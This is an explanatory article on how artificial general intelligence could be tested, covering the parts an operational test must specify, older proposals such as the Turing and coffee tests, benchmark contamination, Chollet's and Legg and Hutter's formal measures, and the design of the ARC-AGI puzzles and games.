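# Operational Tests for Artificial General Intelligence: Unfamiliar Tasks, Human Exams and Original Works

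## What must a test for AGI specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from systems like Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts that researchers adopted the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s out of frustration with such projects, which they thought had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines.

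Until recently, hardly anyone needed to check whether AGI existed. But in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, both said they thought it was here. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. Researchers have proposed a large number of empirical tests for AGI, but none is generally accepted. Many require a system to do one of three things: perform unfamiliar tasks at or above a set human level, pass the exams and test batteries made for people, or produce an original work, such as a book or a scientific theory, without having been trained on it.

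### From a definition to a test

A common loose definition says that an AGI can do any cognitive task a human can do. This works as a description, but a test must specify its terms more precisely. "Any" covers an unlimited number of tasks, so no number of successes would prove the claim, though a single failure would refute it. A tester has to pick a sample and argue that the results would hold for the other tasks. "A human" could mean one person or everybody together, and on the second reading no human would qualify, because nobody can do every cognitive task that somebody else can do. "Cognitive" may or may not include finding the spoons in an unfamiliar kitchen. Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. "Can do" doesn't specify how fast, after how much practice or with what tools.

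Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies at least three unstated parameters in a similar phrase, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. These choices largely determine the verdict. For example, the median adult, the well-educated adult, the domain expert and the whole human population each set a different standard. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition may also leave out whether the system must set its own goals, which is easier to overlook. Without that detail, an evaluator cannot tell whether answers that a user had to prompt for should count. The paper's single author also did all of its scoring, but readers can check this part of the argument themselves.

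More careful definitions can also leave out details that a test needs. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" to "Superhuman". Scientific American reports that their paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill level for comparison. Two evaluators who accept the scale could therefore assign the same system different levels.

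An operational test closes such gaps in advance. It is a procedure with stated tasks, conditions and pass mark that ends in a yes or a no. A complete one has seven parts:

1. The tasks, and how the testers chose them from the wider range that they stand for.
2. The conditions: how much time the system gets, which tools it may use, how much human help it may receive, and which harness it runs in (the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions).
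3. What the system may have seen in training.
4. The comparison group, meaning the people whose results on the same tasks serve as the human baseline.
5. The threshold, the score at which the test counts as passed.
6. The judge, who may be a person or a panel, or whose place a program with an answer key may take.
7. The rule that turns scores into a verdict, including whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

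The harness a test uses and its rule for passing can both decide the outcome. AGI Society lists two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games, with 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal built on tests of human abilities, combines its results into a single AGI Score, but warns that the total could mislead and recommends reporting the full profile of abilities beside it. In any total, a very high score in one area can hide a very low score in another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose a different rule. They set ten quite different tasks and count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Under their rule, a system can fail two tasks outright, but excelling at the others can't make up for a third failure.

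Testers also have to fix all of this before they see any results. Under Aguilera Briones's criteria, a threshold fails as a public standard if anyone can change it afterwards.

### What the older proposals leave open

Proposals to replace the vague question with a procedure predate the term AGI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced "Can machines think?" with an imitation game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing specified a task (conversation on any subject), a condition (text only), a comparison and a judge, but not the number of rounds, their length or the interrogator's qualifications. He forecast that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that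 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes. People often quote this forecast as a pass mark. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a later attempt to tighten the rules. To win the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a program would have had to fool half the judges, roughly speaking, over 30 minutes of free conversation with audio-visual input. The exact conditions were to be set only after a program had won a smaller prize.

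Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably measures progress. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample list, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. His proposal leaves open who decides what is acceptable and what fraction short of all the jobs would be enough. He also loosened the criterion from performing the jobs to having the capability to perform them, which a tester has to estimate rather than observe. To fill these gaps, MIRI proposes a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI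 concedes that probably no single human could pass them all. Its proposal also turns the employment test into a very large human exam, with whatever faults such exams have when a machine takes them.

The coffee test began with Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned his remark into a procedure in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot starts at the front door of a typical home, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with its developers, finds the kitchen and the supplies, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. They compare the robot with a ten-year-old child, who can do this reliably with a little experience. They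 don't specify a number of homes, a success rate or a time limit. The same article gives a good reason to specify them. When the agent, its tasks and its environment are loosely specified, a demonstration may be convincing but very hard for other researchers to repeat or compare with their own.

Of these proposals, only Wozniak's limits what the machine may have learned beforehand, by requiring that the house be unfamiliar. The lack of such a limit in the others is a serious omission for the systems now most in dispute.

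### What a language model has already seen

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the main stage of training, developers run an enormous body of text through it, cut into short pieces. At each point the model calculates how likely every possible next piece is, and the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the piece that actually follows more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text. This requires it to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, and the training also leaves some passages stored nearly word for word. Developers then train the model further on sample answers, and on tasks where a person or a program scores its attempts and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The parameters normally don't change during a test, so the model can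 draw only on what it retained from training and what the tester and the harness give it.

Testers mostly measure such models with benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

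Training exposure is any contact during training with a test item, its answer, or material close enough to give the answer away. If a benchmark's questions are on the public web, the training text may well include them, and the model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Contamination is training exposure that raises a model's score without raising its ability. Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite a later experiment in which performance dropped significantly on newly written questions of the same type as those in GSM8K, and they conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores over the years.

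The standard precaution is a private test set, which the testers keep unpublished so that developers cannot train on it. This stops a model from memorising the answers. It gives less protection when developers try one technique after another on a famous benchmark and keep those that do well, because their methods gradually come to suit that type of question in particular. Bean and colleagues count this as contamination in effect, and it can happen without any items leaking.

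### What a score stands for

A test can have all seven parts in place and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that a test is supposed to measure. Chess is the classic example of the problem. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Beating the world champion was close to ideal as a test, with exact rules, a well-measured comparison group, a clear threshold and no dispute about who had won. Machines passed it without acquiring general intelligence.

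Adding more tasks to a test helps only up to a point, because a system could pass with what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a bundle of separate narrow programs, one per task, behind a simple selector. Reusing existing exams creates another problem. Bean and colleagues observe that a good result on a calculator-free mathematics exam does not predict performance on larger numbers, because the exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

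Statistical evidence also gives reason for caution. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests this on 56 benchmarks and finds that rankings agree as strongly across different supposed abilities as within the same one. One broad ability behind all the scores would produce the same pattern. But in some cases benchmarks with a common design, such as the same answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks with a common subject, which a broad ability explains much less well.

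### Three ways to fill in the parts

A test of unfamiliar tasks measures whether a system can learn on the spot, using problems that its training should not have taught it how to solve. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the player gets no instructions in words and has to infer the goal of each game by exploring it.

Human exams and test batteries already have a scale. In *A Definition of AGI*, a score of 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated person who has mastered every ability tested. Such tests are attractive because specialists have spent decades developing and validating them for people. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that they were designed to distinguish between human beings. A person who does well in the bar exam can usually do much else that the exam leaves out, but one cannot assume the same of a machine.

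The best-known test based on original works is the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot explain by its design. A version with a clearer standard would use a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, and check whether it arrives at a theory scientists published later.

| Part of the test | Unfamiliar tasks | Human exams and batteries | Original works |
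|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New puzzles or games | Existing exams, or tests of separate abilities | A book, a theory, a proof |
| Conditions | Few or no instructions; the harness matters | Time limits and aids set with people in mind | Long projects; human help is hard to rule out |
| Training | Nothing close to the items | Often unrestricted; past papers are public | Neither the work nor a near copy |
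| Comparison group | People new to the same tasks | The people who normally sit the exam | Authors or scientists |
| Threshold | Share solved, or effort relative to people | Pass mark or percentile | No common scale |
| Judge | Usually a program | Answer key or examiner | Readers or specialists |
| Verdict rule | Usually an average over tasks | A total, or a pass in every part | One success might be enough |

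Each kind of test has a different weakness. Exams have the firmest thresholds, but material that prepares a model for them is everywhere in its training text. An original work could be the most impressive evidence, but its scoring is the least settled. Unfamiliar tasks can have exact scoring and a measured human baseline, but they depend on specifying what the system was trained on, because whether a puzzle is unfamiliar depends on what that system has already encountered.

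## When is a task new to an AI system?

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned to, and their skill is good evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not good evidence of this ability, because its programmers may have built the skill in. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses this difference to explain why machines kept passing supposed tests of intelligence without seeming intelligent.

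Testers set unfamiliar tasks to try to draw the same inference about machines. The inference holds only if the task is new to both the system and its developers, and novelty is hard to define because nearly every task resembles an earlier one.

### Degrees of novelty

A task distribution is the range of tasks, with their relative frequencies, from which training or test examples come. The mildest kind of novelty is an unseen example from a familiar distribution. For instance, an image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs is still doing the same task when it classifies a new photograph of a cat. Chollet calls success here local generalization, or robustness.

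A task that combines known skills in a new way is more demanding. For example, a model may have learned to read bus timetables and to convert currencies without ever having needed both to plan a trip. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally requires that a system that can do each of two randomly drawn tasks can usually do the task that combines them, with only a moderate increase in resources. Without the limit on resources, a system could succeed by trying everything.

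An out-of-distribution task differs in kind from those a system was trained on. Chollet calls handling such tasks across a wide scope "extreme generalization", where new tasks share only abstract features with earlier ones. Between local and extreme generalization he places broad generalization, which is the ability to handle a whole category of related situations, including ones the developers could not foresee. One of his examples is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

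How new a task is depends on how it is described. A puzzle game without instructions looks like a new kind of task, but it becomes a new combination of old skills if it is described as recognising shapes, counting them and remembering what each button did. If tasks are broken into small enough parts, none of them is new. A tester who calls a task unfamiliar therefore has to say what the system is allowed to know already. Chollet proposes limiting this to knowledge that people seem to have from birth. His list, taken from developmental psychology, includes the knowledge that objects hold together and persist and that some things act towards goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry.

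It also matters whether the task is new to the system's developers. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A puzzle could be new to the program, but Evans knew the type and had worked out the general solution himself. Similarly, some later tests for game-playing systems used levels that the system had never played, but developers had the program that generated the levels and could produce as much practice material as they liked. Chollet therefore asks for developer-aware generalization, meaning success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

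### Buying skill

Chollet's central argument is that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge, which he calls priors, or enough experience, meaning training data. Deep Blue is his example of a system made almost entirely of priors.

To show how far experience alone can go, he describes a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with a suitable action. For a situation it hasn't stored, the table uses the action for the most similar one it has. With enough stored situations, it could play any game for which someone can generate unlimited practice. More data improves its play but not its ability to handle something different, because the rule for judging similarity stays the same.

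His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet concluded that the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to a lookup table. That description fits badly with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, though he allowed that later methods might generalize better. His more basic point is that an observer cannot tell from a score on a known task how much of the skill came from training data and built-in knowledge that the developers supplied. That point doesn't depend on how good current systems are.

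### Skill per unit of exposure

His remedy is to measure how efficiently a system turns what it has been given into skill. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The fraction at the end does most of the work. All three quantities in it rest on algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a very short loop prints them, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. H(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it gets b for free. Chollet treats the solution to a task as a program too, so he can ask how much of the solution some other piece of information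 already contains. The terms are:

- T is a task within the scope, and Avg takes the average over all of them.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would set ω to zero for tasks with no relevance to people.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training on the task, and p is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that learns the task half the time loses half the credit.
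- P stands for priors: the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before it starts on the task, or (H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)) / H(solution).
- E stands for experience: the relevant new information the system receives at each step of training, added up and divided by H(solution). Repeating something the system has already absorbed adds nothing. Repeating something it failed to absorb counts again.
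- GD stands for generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

Chollet describes generalization difficulty as the share that those two things explain, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained. He must mean the unexplained share, since he says the difficulty is zero when the training solution already works in the evaluation.

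One of his examples shows what the missing share can consist of. A system receives two labelled points on a line, −0.75 marked false and 0.15 marked true. One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the shorter rule discarded.

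In an example with invented numbers, three systems each reach the required skill of 0.8 on a single task, with ω set to 1 and one curriculum that is certain to occur.

| System | Skill | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.2 |
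| Stored solution | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 × 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three systems the same score. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is four times as intelligent as the slow one. The slow learner's experience exceeds 1 because it needed the same information several times. The third system scores zero because the answer was built into it.

No one can work out these numbers for a real system because there is no general method for calculating algorithmic complexity. The formula can therefore guide the design of a test but cannot be used as one. Chollet recommends a cruder method, which is to take systems with similar priors and compare how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill on the same tasks.

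Even this version is difficult to apply to language models. By his definition, a model's priors on a new task include whatever it has retained from its training text. Only the relevant part counts against the model, so when it solves a grid puzzle, knowledge of medieval history adds very little to the penalty, but exposure to similar puzzles adds a lot. To estimate the penalty, a tester would have to know what was in the training text and how similar it was to the task.

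Efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the true definition, and he accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task exactly as specified. A company that needs its invoices processed can ignore how the software learned to do it, but someone who claims a system is general can't, because that claim covers tasks nobody has listed yet.

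### An average over all computable environments

An earlier proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), includes every task instead of choosing a list. It informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then interprets "wide" about as broadly as mathematics allows. An environment is anything that exchanges signals with an agent and gives it rewards. In one example, two coins are tossed on each turn, and the agent guesses the number of heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a capable agent will notice and change its guess.

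Their measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K, which is algorithmic complexity under another letter, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

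The sum ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its total is very low. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it picks up easy regularities in many environments. Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter do not deduct for built-in knowledge. An agent has to learn which environment it is in, and it earns more reward if it learns faster, but an agent that starts with useful assumptions keeps their full benefit.

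Legg and Hutter's measure cannot be computed. Proving that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter offer the measure as a definition, not a practical test, and suggest that testers might approximate it by generating random environments and weighting each by the length of its program.

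José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test is related to their measure but can be used in practice. It consists of letter sequences graded by a computable substitute for K. One item is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the next letter is g, because two sequences alternate, one stepping backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards by two. People have taken the test, with results that Legg and Hutter call intuitively reasonable, but it covers a much smaller range of problems than their definition.

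The weighting causes a deeper problem, which better approximations would not remove. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal as a motivation for the measure. The argument does have a gap, because a rule for choosing between explanations isn't obviously a guide to which abilities should count most in a test. Under the weighting, the simplest environments dominate the total, whether or not anyone cares about them. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether a human would score very well compared to some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

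"Simplest" also depends on the programming language used to measure length, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that environment X takes 5 bits and environment Y takes 8, and that one agent earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y while another earns 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y. The first agent scores much higher overall, but in a language where X takes 8 bits and Y takes 5, the second does. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change in this way. They expected the effect to be small for very capable machines and simple languages, but had no elegant solution.

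There is no neutral way to weight tasks. Under the No Free Lunch theorem, all optimization methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so methods differ only when some problems count for more than others. Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence should openly use the range of human tasks. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to problems that a short computer program can describe. Either choice affects which systems score highest.

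### General relative to what?

Majumdar takes this point much further by defining AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. The breadth condition, for instance, requires the agent to reach a set level of performance with a probability of at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the tolerated share of failures. Other conditions cover adaptation, transfer, robustness, tool use and several other properties. He argues that if nobody has specified the distribution, the statement "this system is an AGI" is undefined rather than true or false.

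It is reasonable to demand this of people who make such claims, and a test that names its tasks already meets the demand. The theorems meant to show something stronger are less convincing. Majumdar proves that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another by taking a task the agent does well and a task it does badly, and treating each as an entire distribution. A single task is not an acceptable sample of general ability, so the proof leaves open whether the same system could pass under one serious attempt at a broad distribution and fail under another.

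Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average over all mixtures of a fixed list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. The theorem is correct, but Majumdar's conclusion that no standard can be independent of the distribution doesn't follow from it. An agent that passes every task on the list passes whatever the tasks' relative frequencies. Requiring this is a severe standard, and somebody still has to write the list.

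He also claims that an arbitrarily small shift in the distribution can destroy an agent's status as an AGI, but his proof requires a shift larger than δ. Suppose a test tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. The system will still meet the breadth condition after any change that moves less than four percentage points of the distribution, even if it fails every new task. The claim does hold for a system exactly at the pass mark, or for a test that tolerates no failures. A companion theorem about robustness has a similar defect, since its proof works only when the tolerance is zero. Test designers can protect against small shifts by requiring systems to pass by a margin.

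Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. Under this theorem, no single method can correctly determine from the code of every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He infers that a system cannot certify its own generality either, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such a certificate are ill-posed.

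Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited budgets, and he doesn't show that the theorem carries over to them. If every run has to stop, a tester can run the agent on a task and observe the result. If the set of tasks is infinite, claims about every single task can still be undecidable, but his definition tolerates a share of failures. A tester who knew the distribution of tasks could in principle run enough of them to cover 99.9% of it, and so learn the failure rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. The result would be undecided only if the failure rate was very close to the allowed limit. Even where Rice's theorem does apply, it only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so a tester may still be able to establish a fact about a particular program.

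In practice, testers would draw a sample of tasks. Majumdar argues that no finite record of results can settle the matter for all distributions at once, and distinguishing a failure rate of 4.9% from one of 5.1% would take an enormous sample. Clear cases need much smaller samples. If a system failed on 10% of a distribution, 50 randomly drawn tasks would expose at least one failure about 99.5% of the time. But nobody has a register of human cognitive tasks to draw from at random, and every existing test uses tasks that somebody thought of and found convenient to score. This seems to be a larger obstacle to certifying AGI than undecidability is.

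### Whether people are general

Generality may always depend on a choice of tasks, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even human beings are not a secure example of it. In their view, evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. Bats navigate by echo, which people cannot do at a high level.

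Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is a good argument against the idea that humans are universal learners. It is a much weaker argument against AGI in the sense of roughly human breadth, which doesn't require universality. Chollet had already said that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, and compared it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but isn't equipped for the surface of Venus. Goldfeder and colleagues call this limited generality a contradiction in terms. They anticipate the objection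 that the dispute is only about a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be true, but a test's designers can state its scope precisely whichever term they use.

The chess example also conflates skill with the efficiency of learning it, which Chollet treats separately. It compares skill without accounting for how much prior knowledge and practice went into acquiring it, so a program that outplays Carlsen may still be a far less efficient learner.

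Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they define as the ability to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and to fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This measure is close to Chollet's efficiency, and it avoids having to test every skill directly. They also require a useful definition to be assessable, but theirs is incomplete in this respect because someone still has to decide which tasks are important and which of those are new to the system.

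### Keeping the skill and changing the task

A tester can study novelty without measuring it directly by altering a familiar task so that the same skill should still be enough. For example, addition in base nine uses the same carrying procedure as addition in base ten but appears in far less of the world's text. If a system does well in base ten and badly in base nine, some of its success at ordinary addition probably came from familiarity. Legg and Hutter use the same idea when they remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

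Deeper alterations to a test reveal more. The newly written questions in the style of GSM8K were only unseen examples of a known kind. The drop in scores on them is evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how a model would perform if the rules changed, and a model whose scores didn't drop might still depend on having practised that type of question. OpenAI Five faced a more severe change when its public opponents began to play in ways it couldn't handle.

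A drop doesn't prove that a system lacks general ability, though, because people show such drops too. Given a small number of points on a map, people quickly find a route close to the shortest, but they do very badly when asked for the longest route through the same points. Chollet reports that they do worse than an extremely simple rule, which is to always go next to the farthest point. His explanation is that the shortest-route problem resembles the navigation for which human perception evolved.

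So a comparison between the familiar and the altered version needs a human baseline on both. Without one, a tester may attribute to the machine a weakness that people share, or mistake the effect of a harder task for a weakness in the machine. Once developers have seen the alteration, they can also generate thousands of training examples in base nine, and the task will no longer be unfamiliar to the next model.

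## What do the ARC puzzles and games measure, and what did passing them show?

Developers can practise on a type of task as soon as they have seen it, so a lasting test of unfamiliar tasks needs a supply of new ones. ARC-AGI, which Chollet began in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is an attempt to provide that supply. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he co-founded with Mike Knoop, now develops the series and awards prizes for open-source solutions. The first two versions are sets of grid puzzles, and the third is a set of small computer games. When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored close to the maximum in one of its two harnesses.

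### Solving a grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented example, the first grid of the first pair has three separate blue shapes, of two, four and seven cells, on a black background. The second grid is the same except that the seven-cell shape is red. The next pair has four blue shapes in different positions, and again the largest one turns red. To solve the puzzle, a person would notice that touching cells of one colour form an object, count the cells in each object, find the largest, and copy the test grid with that object coloured red. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

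The puzzle requires only core knowledge, which means inborn concepts such as objects and small numbers. Chollet would limit a test to these concepts. For the games, the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also allows basic physics such as gravity and bouncing. Designers may not use letters, digits, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". These limits matter because a language model can answer many questions from memory, but memory helps much less with a rule about blue shapes.

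The official list of core knowledge doesn't cover everything the grid puzzles use. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of claims that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, points out that several puzzles use the logical operations AND, OR and NOT.

A solver can also produce a correct grid without using the intended rule. Suppose the rule is to recolour the largest blue shape, and that shape is also the lowest one in every example and in the test grid. A solver that recoloured the lowest shape would get full marks. Puzzle writers can vary the examples to exclude the shortcuts they think of, but a model may find others. To check whether a model used the intended rule, a tester would have to ask it to state the rule, or give it more grids on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers.

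### How the grids became familiar

Progress on the first version was slow for years. The winner of the 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's paper on the second version, reports that the best score then stayed around 34% until early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2020. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. Much of the advance came from test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. OpenAI's o3 also did well at the end of that year. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

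The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. People take about five minutes per puzzle instead of about 30 seconds. When it launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for pure language models and single-digit scores for reasoning systems, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. The news site The Decoder reported that one leading 2024 team's program, which had scored 53.5% on the first version, scored only 3% on the second. Much of that program's skill may have been specific to the earlier puzzles, but some of the drop must come from the new puzzles being harder, since they take people ten times as long.

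A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, using a small model and machine-generated practice puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that competition entries run under limits on computing resources. Commercial models have since scored well above these entries.

The foundation now suspects that the grids have become familiar to the leading models. Its paper describes how a developer could train for them. A model writes new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them, and a program checks its answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, a private test puzzle may be so similar to several practice puzzles that the model hardly has to adapt.

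The foundation's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI's files store each colour as a digit, and the testers gave the model the digits without naming the benchmark or explaining the code. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta". It had therefore almost certainly met ARC-AGI material in training, which is unsurprising because most of the puzzles are public. This exposure doesn't establish contamination, because knowing the colour code doesn't solve a puzzle, and nobody has measured how much of the model's score depended on practice. The foundation leaves open whether any such training was deliberate.

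So a type of task can become familiar even if every item in the private test set stays secret. In Chollet's terms, the test then shifts from measuring broad generalization back towards measuring local generalization. The foundation concluded that private tasks must differ in kind from any published examples, and built the games on that principle.

### Playing a game without instructions

According to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, argued that models' training data already included material about Pokémon, so a tester couldn't separate what the models learned while playing from what they recalled. The foundation therefore set up its own studio to make new games instead of using existing ones.

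Each ARC-AGI-3 game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player is told which controls are available, but not the rules or the goal.

In an invented game of this kind, the screen might show a white square in a walled area, a yellow bent shape in one corner, an orange patch, and an empty outline of the bent shape, rotated. The player presses each key and finds that four move the white square. Crossing the orange patch gives the yellow shape a quarter turn. The player guesses that the goal is to make the shape match the outline, works out that this takes two more crossings, makes them, and moves the square to the outline. The level ends, which confirms the guess. The next level adds a patch that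 changes the shape's colour, and a later one requires changing both rotation and colour, with walls in the way.

The foundation says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Its earlier puzzles mainly tested modelling, because the solver received all the evidence at once and was told what to produce. In the games, the player has to choose which evidence to collect, and each attempt uses an action.

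Every game has at least six levels. The first teaches the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned, so a shortcut that works by coincidence early on is likely to fail later. The designers also checked whether any two games were too similar, using a test that resembles Chollet's use of program length. Two games are too similar if one program can play both and is no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. For example, if each game needs a 1,000-line program, the pair fails the test if a single 1,000-line program can play both.

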